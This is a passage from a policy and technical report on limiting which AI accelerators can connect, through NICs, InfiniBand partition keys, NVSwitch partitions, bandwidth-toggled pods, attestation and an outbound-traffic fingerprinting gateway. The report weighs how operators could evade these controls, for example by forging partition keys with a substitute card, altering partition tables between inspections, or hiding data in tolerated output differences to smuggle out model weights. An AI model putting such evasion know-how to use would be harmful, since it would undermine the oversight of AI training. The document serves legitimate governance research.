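Nvidia demonstrated the system live and presented measurements in which bandwidth rose in proportion to the number of NICs. An independent test with thousands of changing rules would be more convincing, but a peer limit needs fairly few rules. With four accelerators to a tray, the example cluster would have 288 DPUs. Each DPU would hold the list for its tray, and the cluster's 1,152 NICs would apply these lists.

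This is close to the architecture that a peer limit in the NIC would need. The host does not control the rules, and hardware checks cover all the tray's network connections. Again, it lacks a rule that the operator cannot change.

### Partition keys

InfiniBand adapters can restrict peers more simply, without a DPU. The operator divides the network into partitions, and each packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits hold the partition's number, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. Each port has a table of the keys it may use, according to RDMAmojo (2014), a technical reference site.

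An InfiniBand network card, or adapter, discards any packet whose partition number is not in its table, and any packet whose sender and receiver are both only limited members of the partition. A switch next to the adapter can make the same checks, but the IETF's *InfiniBand Partitioning* notes that partitioning is required in adapters and optional in switches. This is one reason to enforce limits in the adapter in an InfiniBand cluster.

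Only the subnet manager can write to the table, using a separate management key that the adapter checks, so software on the server cannot change it. Nvidia's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* claims that even an attacker with full administrative access to a server cannot override the keys.

### One connection request in the example cluster

Suppose the example cluster uses InfiniBand and a regulator allows pods of 144 accelerators, which fill two racks. Racks 1 and 2 form partition 18, and racks 3 and 4 form partition 34. Accelerator A is in rack 1, C is in rack 2 and D is in rack 3.

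Before training starts, the subnet manager writes two entries into each NIC's table. One makes the NIC a full member of its pod's partition, and the other makes it a limited member of the default partition, which connects every device to the subnet manager. The second membership has to be limited because full members of the default partition could communicate with one another regardless of pod.

A training program on A's server now asks for a connection to C:

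1. The program looks up C's network address and partition. It tells A's NIC which entry in the table to use, but it cannot supply a key of its own.
2. A's NIC marks the request with partition 18 and sends it through the scale-out switches.
3. C's NIC finds partition 18 in its own table and lets the request through. C's side replies.
4. The two NICs set up the connection in hardware, and data can move directly between the accelerators' memories. The receiving NIC goes on checking the key in every packet.

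If the program tries to connect to D instead, it can still use only the two entries in A's table. With partition 18, D's NIC finds no match and discards the request. With the default partition, the numbers match, but A and D are both limited members, so D's NIC discards that request as well. The network records a violation for the administrator. Comparing a few bits is easy at full line rate, so the check hardly slows permitted traffic.

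In this example, A's card restricts which keys the program can use, but D's card rejects the packets. The operator could therefore replace A's card with one that can write any key. There are only 32,768 possible partition numbers, and if the new card used 34, D's unmodified card would accept its packets. The switch next to A could still catch them if the operator had turned on its optional check.

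Nvidia's security guidelines for InfiniBand acknowledge this kind of weakness. They describe the keys as access tokens with no cryptographic role and warn that an untrusted adapter can give the subnet manager a false identity. They recommend a fixed file that lists which device belongs on each switch port.

The operator normally runs the subnet manager too, so a regulator would have to run it or approve its settings. The operator might still switch it off. The management key can have a time limit, after which another manager can take over the port, so that a network can recover from a faulty subnet manager. Setting the limit to zero makes the protection permanent but makes recovery harder.

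### The same request with encryption

A DPU could make the check much harder to fake. When the program on A's server asks for C, the first packet would go to the DPU's Arm cores, which would look for C's card in a signed list of public keys. If the card was listed, the two DPUs would authenticate each other and agree on a session key, perhaps with the encrypted cluster formation protocol described earlier. A's DPU would then load the session key and a forwarding rule into the hardware, and the rest of the data would move at full speed. If the program asked for D, the DPU would load neither, and the hardware would drop the packets. A substitute card could copy an approved card's address, but it could not obtain a session key without that card's private key.

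Much of the necessary hardware is already on sale. Nvidia's datasheet for the ConnectX-9 network card lists circuits for AES-GCM, the combination of encryption and authentication that Petrie and Aarne use in their cost estimate. The card also starts only with authentic firmware, requires secure updates and supports attestation. Additional software would have to reject unapproved partners and prevent the operator from controlling the list of approved ones.

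*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes possible authorities over such rules, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjustments within a set range. Swapping one failed card for another could count as a minor adjustment, while doubling the size of a pod would need much wider agreement.

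Encryption between cards doesn't restrict which accelerators connect, because the keys identify only the cards. If an operator moved an approved card to another server, it would work with any accelerator there. The card could require the accelerator to authenticate at startup, and Nvidia's recent GPUs have the keys to do so. But the limit would then depend again on the accelerator's maker, and on a signature from inside the accelerator, which is a black box. The alternative is to fix the card and the accelerator together in an enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne think a third party might be able to add to existing hardware.

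## The case for separate switches

Enforcing a peer limit in the switches requires no change to the accelerators or their network cards. It also involves far fewer devices. The example cluster has 1,152 accelerators and as many network cards, but only 212 switches and switch trays. Every network card plugs into one of 36 leaf switches, so a rule for the whole scale-out network needs only those 36 switches.

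Switches are also easy to inspect. A link port is a circuit inside a chip and a NIC is inside a server, but a switch is a separate box with a serial number on its case and cables in its ports. An inspector can count the boxes, follow the cables and compare both with a plan of the cluster, without seeing the operator's code, data or model weights. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer can report its training selectively unless a regulator knows which devices the cluster included, and these inspections would help with that problem.

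A rule for switches could cover chips that have no governance features. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers what would happen if developers learned to train large models on consumer chips, which have much slower connections than data-centre accelerators. As one response, it suggests regulating the high-capacity switches that might be needed to connect such chips at speed.

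A switch can restrict only the traffic that passes through it, so the limit could be bypassed with direct cables between chips or with optical circuit switches, which redirect light without reading packets. Scale-up and scale-out networks also use different switches with different controls, so a regulator would need a rule for each.

### Routing tables and partitions in one server

Nvidia's scale-up switches, called NVSwitches, forward packets using routing tables, which list the ports that lead to each destination. Whoever writes the tables therefore decides which GPUs can reach each other. A partition is a group of GPUs that may communicate over NVLink.

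In servers with eight GPUs, a program called Fabric Manager, which runs on the server with administrator privileges, sets this up. In older servers, Fabric Manager writes the routing tables itself, according to a guide that Nvidia (2019) has revised many times since. In Blackwell servers, a second program, adapted by Nvidia from the InfiniBand subnet manager, writes them, but Fabric Manager still handles the partitions and the routing on the GPUs' side.

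A cloud company can use partitions to divide a server among several customers. In one arrangement, Fabric Manager runs in a virtual machine of its own, separate from the customers' machines. On an H100 server, the process is as follows:

1. The cloud company's software picks an unused partition from a list of supported ones.
2. It asks Fabric Manager to activate the partition.
3. Fabric Manager starts any links that are not yet running and programs the switches to deny access to GPUs outside the partition.
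4. The software starts the customer's virtual machine with the GPUs in that partition.
5. When the customer leaves, Fabric Manager disables the partition's routing.

The switches normally keep these settings even if Fabric Manager's virtual machine shuts down, so the restriction does not depend on a program running continuously. But a regulator could not freeze every setting, because from the H100 generation onwards, the feature that adds up gradients inside the switch needs adjustments while a customer's program is running. The GPUs request these adjustments by sending special packets to Fabric Manager. An enforced limit would have to fix the partitions and still allow the adjustments.

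Partitions can only make the group smaller than eight GPUs. The circuit board sets the limit of eight, because Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 and Blackwell boards do not support NVLink connections to a second board.

### Partitions across a rack

In a rack of 72 GPUs, the control software runs on one of the switches. Nvidia calls it NMX-Controller, and it combines a subnet manager with a rack-wide version of Fabric Manager. The rack starts with a default partition, which, according to Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, allows all the GPUs to communicate. Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* explains how an administrator can split the rack in two:

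1. Log in to the rack's lead switch and delete the default partition.
2. Create two empty partitions.
3. Assign 36 GPUs to each, one command at a time, by the GPU's identity number or by its position in the rack.
4. Reset the GPUs so that they register the change.

Nvidia warns that the change disrupts running work and advises operators to schedule a maintenance window. For a peer limit, the effect would depend on whether the administrator assigned GPUs by identity number or by position. A partition based on identity numbers resembles a fixed set, because it lists particular chips. One based on positions would presumably admit whatever GPU is in the slot, which makes repairs simpler but also lets an operator swap chips between pods.

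Nvidia says that GPUs in different partitions cannot communicate over NVLink, that no partition can extend beyond the rack's own NVLink network, and that a GPU belongs to only one partition at a time. However, it also says that partitions do not isolate other networks or storage, so the two halves of a divided rack could still exchange data through their NICs.

The promise also protects customers from each other, but it doesn't protect a regulator from the administrator. The administrator can split the rack with 75 commands (one deletion, two creations and 72 assignments), most of which a short script can issue, and can reunite it with about as many.

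Joining two racks is harder because the switches have no free ports. If each GPU has 18 links, as in Nvidia's eight-GPU Blackwell servers, a rack's 72 GPUs need 1,296 switch ports. The rack has exactly that many, with nine switch trays, two chips per tray and 72 ports per chip. An operator would have to disconnect some GPUs before extending the scale-up network to the next rack.

### Rules in scale-out switches

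The switches between racks need a different approach because they are built to connect everything. On an InfiniBand network, the subnet manager discovers what is plugged in where, assigns addresses and sets the routing tables, as Nvidia's documentation explains. Ethernet switches commonly work out their routes by exchanging information with one another. In either case, the operator can add restrictions at the switch:

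- A port map records which NIC belongs on which port, so that an unexpected device stands out.
- An access list is a set of rules for permitting or dropping packets, based on their source, destination or port of arrival.
- Partition keys, described earlier for InfiniBand adapters, also work at the switch if the operator turns on the optional check. The switch then drops packets whose key is not allowed on that port.

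Rules based on the port where a packet arrives suit a peer limit best. Software on a server may be able to forge a packet's source address, but it cannot change which switch port the server's cable is plugged into. Such a rule could also stop the substitute network card described earlier. If accelerator A's port on the leaf switch accepted only packets marked with partition 18 or the default partition, the switch would drop any packet marked with partition 34.

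When a cluster starts up, Nvidia's management software for InfiniBand puts every adapter into one default partition as a full member, so all the servers can communicate until somebody changes the settings.

An operator could also separate pods by cabling alone. In the example cluster, where four racks fill exactly nine leaf switches, the operator could divide the 32 spine switches into four groups of eight and give each set of four racks its own group. Each leaf switch would run four cables to each of its eight spine switches (4 × 8 = 32), and each spine switch would still use 36 ports (9 × 4). The same 68 switches would form four separate networks of 288 accelerators, with no loss of speed within each network. An inspector would only need to confirm that no cables ran between the networks, apart from any slow connection the rule allowed.

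### Scher and Thiergart's pods

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a detailed scheme for pods separated by networking equipment. The scheme is meant for treaties under which one state would have to show another that a known data centre was not training a large model. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state tempted to cheat would have plenty of money and expertise.

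Each pod would have fast links inside but would connect to everything else through equipment with a physical toggle, which allows either a standard speed, such as 400 Gb/s, or a very low one, such as 1 Mb/s. Inspectors would visit regularly at random times, and cameras would show whether anyone had moved the toggle or altered the cables. The inspectors would also monitor the supply of networking parts, in case someone had made a "slow" cable faster than it appeared. A hidden radio is another risk, because even the 500 Mb/s of a 5G phone could support some joint training. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

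The scheme draws on RAND's fixed set, but it uses networking equipment that an operator could add to chips already in use. In exchange, the state being checked has to let inspectors into its data centres.

#### Why inference needs less bandwidth

The limit is meant to stop training without stopping inference, the use of a finished model. Pods that train a model together have to exchange gradients, which are far larger than the text that a pod running inference receives and sends. Inference also needs fewer chips than training, which spreads over thousands. Scher and Thiergart estimate that about ten chips could hold one of the best models of 2024, although groups of perhaps 128 are more efficient.

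They based their figures on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s for most of its training, so they chose 128 as the pod size. At two bytes per weight, a gradient is about 810 GB, and each training step took 6.2 seconds. For inference, they scaled up Meta's figure of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on 16 GPUs to get 40,000 tokens a second for the pod. They allowed 17 bits per token, enough to number every entry in a vocabulary of 128,000.

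| Traffic across the pod's boundary, in one direction | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients in ordinary training | 810 GB every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients in training adapted to slow links | 8.1 GB every 620 seconds | 13.1 MB/s |
| Text for inference | 40,000 tokens a second × 17 bits | 85 KB/s |
| Proposed limit | | 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, but developers can narrow the gap by adapting their training to slow links. Experiments with models of up to about a billion weights suggested that pods could train separately for at least 100 steps before sharing results. Another experiment compressed gradients 117-fold, though only when adjusting a model that had already been trained. Scher and Thiergart round each saving to 100 and multiply them to get a 10,000-fold reduction, which they acknowledge is a rough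 estimate. A limit of 1 Mb/s would still make the adapted run about 100 times slower, while leaving inference nearly 1.5 times the bandwidth it needs.

They also consider pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes on intermediate results for every token. They estimate that this method needs at least 1,000 times as much bandwidth as inference, compared with 1.5 million times as much for ordinary training. In their example, a developer claims to run inference on 128 pods but secretly trains one very deep model across all 16,384 chips. At 1 Mb/s, the system would process 12.5 tokens a second. A 100-fold improvement would raise that to 1,250, compared with 2.6 million a second when Meta trained Llama.

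#### Loading a model

At the 1 Mb/s limit, loading the 810 GB model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator move the toggle to the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, but they leave the details to later work.

The length of these fast periods would matter a great deal. If a pod could exchange only one set of gradients in each period, it would have to train alone for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 100 to 500 steps in the experiments. But in an hour, a single 400 Gb/s connection can carry 180 terabytes, enough for more than 200 copies of the gradient. The equipment should probably limit how much data can be sent in each fast period, as well as how often these periods occur.

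The pod size also fits some clusters better than others. In the example cluster, 128 NICs fill exactly four leaf switches, so the scale-out network divides evenly into nine pods. But a pod does not fill a whole number of racks. The first pod would take all of rack 1 and 56 accelerators from rack 2, so the operator would also have to partition rack 2's scale-up switches to separate those 56 from the remaining 16.

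#### The limits that Scher and Thiergart acknowledge

Scher and Thiergart consider the idea highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years, although the toggle would probably require new hardware. They present their bandwidth figures only as an illustration. To set a real limit, regulators would need information from developers about their private methods, and they would have to revise the limit as training over slow links improved. Scher and Thiergart think such improvements are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and text completely.

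Images, audio and video are a more immediate problem because a model that produces them may need more than 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Even for text, the margin is small. A pod that processed ten times as many tokens as the one in their example would need 850 KB/s, nearly seven times the limit. They expect operators could compress text to less than one bit per token, which would cut the requirement at least 17-fold and bring it back under the limit.

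Changes in how developers train models could do more damage. If most of the work were running a model to generate data for its successor, the pods could do it at full speed, because it is inference. Better algorithms might also reduce the computation a dangerous model requires.

Finally, the limit is easy to remove. A government can relax it if large training runs become safe, and can leave the treaty by changing the networking equipment. This also means the equipment would do little to restrain a government that had openly decided to break the agreement. Scher and Thiergart count the flexibility as a possible benefit, but advise something more permanent for a limit that has to last decades.

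### What Protected PCIe can prove

Inspectors may not have to rely entirely on visits, because some switches can already attest to their own condition. Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode for Hopper servers treats four NVSwitches as trusted devices alongside eight GPUs.

Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. According to Nvidia's *Protected PCIE Verifier*, a confidential computing system would ordinarily treat the switches as untrusted. In this mode the switches handle readable data, so a customer needs to verify them as well as the GPUs.

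Nvidia's *Architecture* describes how the verification tool works. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is in the right mode. It collects signed evidence from the GPUs and then the switches, and compares the evidence with a policy. A topology check is then supposed to confirm that the devices are connected as expected. Finally, the tool marks the GPUs as ready for work. In the sample run in Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, eight GPUs and four switches pass every stage.

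A successful result is good evidence that all twelve devices are genuine and run approved firmware. The switch evidence can also help show which GPUs are connected. Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* lists fields for secure boot, debugging and a switch's connections to GPUs. If all four switches listed the same eight GPUs, a verifier could reasonably conclude that those GPUs formed one scale-up group. But the connections field is optional, and Nvidia's description of the topology check does not specify what the tool compares.

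For a peer limit, the result has a larger gap because it covers only the scale-up network inside one server, which cannot extend to a second board anyway. The server could be one of thousands in a training run and still pass, because the tool does not check what the NICs connect to. According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), NICs cannot read GPU memory directly in this mode. Data for other servers therefore has to take a slower route through the CPU's memory, which might discourage joint training but does not prevent it. The result also describes the server only at the time of the test.

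### Enforcing a rule or inspecting the settings

Attestation for rack-scale switches covers more components. Nvidia's list for a switch tray in a Blackwell rack includes the firmware of the switch chips and the management controller, the startup code of the tray's CPU and the programs that load its operating system. It still omits the partition table, the setting that matters most to a peer limit, so a tray could pass the same attestation whether its rack had one partition of 72 GPUs or two of 36.

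An inspector could log in to the switch and read the partition table, but the administrator could change the table as soon as the inspector left. An operator could merge its partitions, train a model for a month and divide them again before the next visit. To rule that out, the regulator would need a reliable record of every change, which the operator must not be able to edit.

A switch that enforced the rule would reject the change. It would accept a new partition table or access list only with the regulator's signature, and would keep the last approved version when it restarted. It could also include a hash of the table in its attestation, so that the regulator could check the settings remotely. To break the rule, the operator would have to defeat the switch's security, replace the switch or run cables around it. Inspectors could concentrate on checking that the approved switches were still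 in place and that every cable went where it should.

Nvidia's current switches already have much of what this requires, including hardware partitions and signed attestation. Nvidia would have to add the signature check and remove the administrator's power to bypass it. Until a switch works this way, inspectors have reason to prefer separation that they can see. An operator can still move Scher and Thiergart's toggle or run a cable between two separate groups of spine switches, but a camera can record both actions, whereas a change to a routing table is invisible from outside. The scale-out network in the example cluster has 2,304 cables to watch, half between NICs and leaf switches and half between leaf and spine switches. A frontier cluster a hundred times larger would have at least 230,000.

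## The case for combining placements, and the case against peer limits

Each placement leaves the operator some way around the limit, such as sending data by another route, moving an approved card to a different server or rewriting a switch's settings. One response is to enforce the limit in several places at once. Critics of peer limits instead doubt that the limit is worth enforcing anywhere.

### Several checks on the same route

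Petrie and Aarne suggest that governance functions could go into several existing components, including switches, to provide defence in depth. An attacker who defeated one protection would still face another. Petrie and Aarne don't develop the idea, but the example cluster shows how it might work.

Suppose, for illustration, that the operator has a 10% chance of secretly defeating any particular check. If the link ports check the scale-up route and the NICs check the scale-out route, the operator needs to defeat only one of these checks to join pods together. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the switches on each network also check the traffic, the operator has to defeat two checks on the same route, and its chance of success falls to 1% for each route, or about 2% overall.

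This arithmetic assumes that the checks fail independently. If the same company makes the card and the switch, one stolen signing key or one firmware bug might defeat both, and the operator's chance would rise back towards 19%. Petrie and Aarne propose using governance processors from different manufacturers, which would help, but they warn that this could also make sabotage easier, because an attacker might need to compromise only one processor to disrupt the chip.

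More checks also mean more accidental failures. If four components must approve every connection, their lists have to match, and a mistake in one could stop a healthy rack. A simpler arrangement would block traffic in one place and only record it elsewhere. The NICs might enforce the limit, for example, while the leaf switches logged any traffic between pods. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker would have to falsify every independent source of data to escape detection. They add that power consumption is hard to fake without physical changes to the equipment.

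### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies similar reasoning to a whole inspection system. It describes six largely independent layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers
- analogue sensors, such as power meters
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
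- national intelligence

For a peer limit, the taps could show whether pods that supposedly worked separately were exchanging gradients. Whistleblowers could report that somebody had rewired the cluster, but how useful they were would depend on how many people knew and how loyal those people were. Taps and whistleblowers wouldn't block the traffic, but an operator that defeated the limit would still risk getting caught.

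The system has to establish four things: that operators describe their declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known clusters are not doing other large jobs, and that there are no hidden clusters. An operator would cheat on whichever is easiest, so its risk of being caught is roughly the lowest of the four risks. Extra checks in known data centres would therefore not help against an undeclared one. A limit built into the accelerators would still apply at a hidden site, which is a reason to combine it with switches that inspectors can see.

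The personnel-based layers could start soonest. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, operators could probably get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure progress substantially.

### Watching the cluster's outside connection

In April, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a proposal that leaves the links between chips alone and monitors the data centre's connection to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that all incoming and outgoing data would have to pass through. The process would be as follows:

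1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, using random numbers that the operator and the inspector generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to signal through their timing.
2. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
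3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. The inspector later picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches and re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same results.

This could verify that declared work accounts for the traffic that left the data centre. An operator that secretly trained a model and sent out its weights would have to explain the traffic.

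The main weakness is that the same model can give slightly different outputs when the facility re-runs it. The check has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use them to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact methods of re-running models could reduce the leak.

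The design also needs physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection exists, and still needs testing on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, whereas one link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 Gb/s. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The traffic that a peer limit restricts never reaches the gateway, so the gateway does not limit peers. All 1,152 accelerators in the example cluster could average their gradients through the spine switches without sending anything outside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device prevents the removal of results from hidden workloads but does not directly prevent the workloads themselves, and they leave taps on the internal network to later work.

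However, the gateway would complement a peer limit where a developer trained one model across several data centres. Gradients travelling between the sites would have to pass through the gateway, even if one company owned all the sites. An operator could also put a gateway around each pod, which would give inspectors a record of the traffic between pods. This would resemble Scher and Thiergart's pods, but with hashes of the traffic as well as a cap on bandwidth.

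### Training over slow links

The most serious objection to peer limits is that developers are learning to train with much less communication. Some people who want strict controls also raise it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for pausing dangerous training runs. The system includes fixed sets, but the paper calls their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable".

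They cite research from Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training about 100-fold, with comparable model performance. How much this matters depends on how low the limit is. In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, exchanging gradients only once every 100 steps would cut the bandwidth each pod needs from 131 GB/s to 1.3 GB/s.

That is close to the 1 GB/s ceiling in the BIS example. Each 810 GB exchange would take 810 seconds, and the training between exchanges would take 620 seconds, so a developer that overlapped the two would lose only about 23% of its speed. At the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart propose, the same exchange would take 75 days. The 100-fold reduction nearly defeats the BIS ceiling, but the 1 Mb/s limit would remain very effective even with the further compression that Scher and Thiergart allow for.

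Publicly reported training runs support the same distinction. In his April survey, Ansari cites startups that trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest of these models are ten times the size of those in the experiments Scher and Thiergart relied on, but about 40 times smaller than the Llama model. A fast internet connection of 1 Gb/s has an eighth of the bandwidth that BIS's example allows, but 1,000 times what Scher and Thiergart propose. The BIS ceiling would therefore probably not stop such runs, but the runs are weak evidence about a limit of 1 Mb/s.

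They are also far from the largest training runs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model with 10 billion weights would need about 1.7 quadrillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, far more than any developer has reported using.

But this does not show that larger runs over slow links are impossible. Other developers may have done larger runs without publishing them. A company with a fast network also has little reason to train a leading model over slow links, but a peer limit would give it a reason to try.

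Supporters can respond by lowering the limit, but a lower limit is more likely to interfere with legitimate work. Ansari notes that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart's figures come closest, but they cover only language models. Ansari rates networking limits built into chips as speculative, his lowest category, and external limits on cluster size as achievable in the near term.

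### Computation over time

Al Ramiah and colleagues also object that a developer could split a large training run into smaller tasks that each stayed within the limit. A peer limit doesn't track the total computation across tasks, so inspectors might never realize that the tasks belonged to one run.

A single pod can also reach a compute threshold if it runs for long enough. At peak speed, 128 H100s would take almost 25 years to reach 10^26 operations, but only about two and a half years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. With chips ten times faster, a pod of the same size would reach the EU's threshold in three months. A regulator would therefore have to keep shrinking the pods as chips improved, or accept that each pod could do more.

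Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that regulators should use fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation, such as licences that expire after a set number of operations. This is a strong argument against relying on peer limits alone, but a weaker one for abandoning them. They acknowledge that a developer could also evade caps on individual chips by dividing its work among many chips, and they suggest limits on cluster size as one possible remedy. Counting operations and restricting connections would therefore each make the other harder to evade.

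### Heim's doubts about hardware

Some of the doubts come from researchers who helped develop these ideas. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, co-wrote the 2024 paper that called technical enforcement "highly speculative". He also co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which lists reasons to distrust the security of AI chips.

In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component for protecting secret keys, even though it had a high security certification. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made. Replacing about four million data-centre GPUs, roughly the number that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

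Heim and his co-authors also think that no rule can stop developers from reaching a given capability forever. Chips become faster and more plentiful, and better algorithms get more out of them. They add that inspectors might verify a technical rule perfectly and still fail to prevent the harm it targets. This criticism applies especially to peer limits, because the number of connected chips is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

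Supporters can accept much of this. Some products have become more secure, such as iPhones, whose protections users once routinely bypassed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* itself includes chip features as one of its six layers, and presents verification as a way to understand new AI capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. By that standard, a peer limit could be useful even if it only delayed large runs for a few years.

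The hardware may not be built in time. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that projects on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the broader system that Petrie and Aarne describe, received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. But no projects were active when the post appeared, and it says that such security hardware is hard to get adopted in general because of high costs and weak commercial incentives.

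### Security risks from built-in controls

Chip companies object that a control built into every accelerator would be a security risk. If a regulator can cut a chip's connections, someone who steals the regulator's keys may be able to do the same, perhaps across thousands of data centres at once. Customers abroad might also suspect that the control was a back door for spying.

Supporters of these mechanisms take the risk seriously. O'Gara and colleagues say any design must protect chip owners from leaks of intellectual property and unauthorised access to their data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that even a network tap could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. It recommends that all parties use the same simple, open-source designs, dismantle a random sample of the devices and physically restrict what the devices can transmit.

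Petrie and Aarne propose similar protections for their guarantee processor. Outsiders could compare its published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor could also run its rules on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Auditors could inspect the configuration, and engineers could vary it without changing what it does, which would make many kinds of hidden circuits impractical.

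The same equipment can also improve security. Petrie and Aarne point out that encrypting the links between accelerators protects model weights from thieves who tap the cables. CNAS (2024) argues more broadly for building controls into hardware. It warns that without export controls, preventing hostile groups from misusing AI could require intrusive surveillance, and suggests that hardware mechanisms might better balance security, competitiveness and democratic values.

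The danger depends heavily on how the peer limit works. A permanent list of partners accepts no remote commands, so an attacker has no shutdown message to forge. With a renewable licence, an attacker who blocked renewals could close the fast links in every cluster that needed them to keep running. Requiring several parties to approve each change would protect against a stolen key, but not against blocked renewals. A long grace period would give operators time to respond, but it would also let a dishonest operator ignore a new limit for longer.

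## Which traffic each placement can stop

A peer limit works only if every route fast enough to be useful passes through a device that enforces the limit. An operator can often evade it with a single unenforced route, because the accelerators in a pod can pool their data over the fast links and send it out through that route.

The speed a route needs depends on the training method. In the Llama example from Scher and Thiergart, ordinary training needs 131 GB/s in each direction across a pod's boundary, while training adapted to slow links needs about 13 MB/s. A regulator worried about the second method has to consider even slow equipment. A 1 Gb/s Ethernet port, like those many servers have for remote management, carries 125 MB/s, nearly ten times what the adapted training needs.

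### How fast the routes are

Nvidia quotes the speed of NVLink, the scale-up network, in gigabytes per second with both directions added together, but rates its network cards, which connect GPUs to the scale-out network, in gigabits per second for one direction. In a Blackwell rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU has 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth by Nvidia's count, or 900 GB/s each way, the figure used in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). A ConnectX-8 network card runs at 800 Gb/s, which is 100 GB/s. The scale-up network is therefore nine times as fast as the scale-out network, although the quoted figures of 1,800 and 800 make the gap look much smaller. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks double both speeds, so the ratio stays the same.

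Some work runs much faster over the faster network. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could in theory generate at most 67 tokens a second for one request if its chips communicated through 50 GB/s network cards, and at most about 1,200 over 900 GB/s links.

For joint training, however, the slower network is fast enough. If the example cluster has Blackwell links and ConnectX-8 network cards, the 72 cards in a rack can send a combined 7,200 GB/s. That is 55 times what ordinary training needs in the Llama example, so two cards would be enough. With the 810 GB gradient split evenly across all 72 cards, each rack could send its share of the traffic in about 0.11 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for a training step.

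### A limit of 72 in the example cluster

Suppose each accelerator may exchange data only with the others in its rack, a pod of 72. The scale-up cabling already ends at the edge of the rack, so data for the 1,080 accelerators outside it has to cross the scale-out network.

A rule in the link ports alone would change nothing in this cluster as built. The ports would accept every partner they can reach, and each accelerator could still send 100 GB/s to other racks through its NIC. The rule would matter only if the operator tried to extend the scale-up cabling.

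A rule in the scale-up switches would stop even less traffic. All 72 accelerators would be in one partition, as they are by default, and the NIC route would stay open. The operator could also bypass the rule by unplugging a link from its switch and running it directly to an accelerator elsewhere. Link ports that checked their partners would refuse that connection.

The NICs are a much better place for this limit. A rule there would block the 100 GB/s route between racks, even for data that goes through the CPU first, as long as it leaves by one of those NICs. But servers often have other network cards. Zhao and colleagues report that each eight-GPU server in DeepSeek's cluster has eight InfiniBand cards for traffic between GPUs and a ninth card, on 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) Ethernet, for storage. A rule that covered only the InfiniBand cards would leave the Ethernet route open. Nine such servers,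 with 72 GPUs, would have 450 GB/s of storage bandwidth, more than three times what ordinary training needs in the Llama example.

A rule in the scale-out switches would block the same traffic between racks and apply to any card plugged into them, including one the operator added later. If storage has its own network, the switches there need the rule too.

The rule also has to be in the leaf switches, because traffic between two NICs on the same leaf switch never reaches the spine. Rack 1 has 72 NICs, which fill two leaf switches and take eight ports on a third. Rack 2 uses the other 24 ports on that switch, so the two racks could exchange 800 GB/s without using a spine switch. Racks 2 and 3 also share a leaf switch, as do racks 3 and 4. A rule in the spine switches alone would therefore leave groups of four racks connected, raising the effective limit from 72 to 288.

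The table shows how much bandwidth each placement would leave open between racks in a cluster with no storage network or other extra cards.

| Rule only in | Traffic covered | Open between racks, per accelerator each way | What new cabling could open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link ports | All scale-up traffic, over any cable | 100 GB/s through the NIC | Nothing faster |
| NICs | All traffic through those cards, including data sent through the CPU | None | Scale-up links to another rack, up to 900 GB/s |
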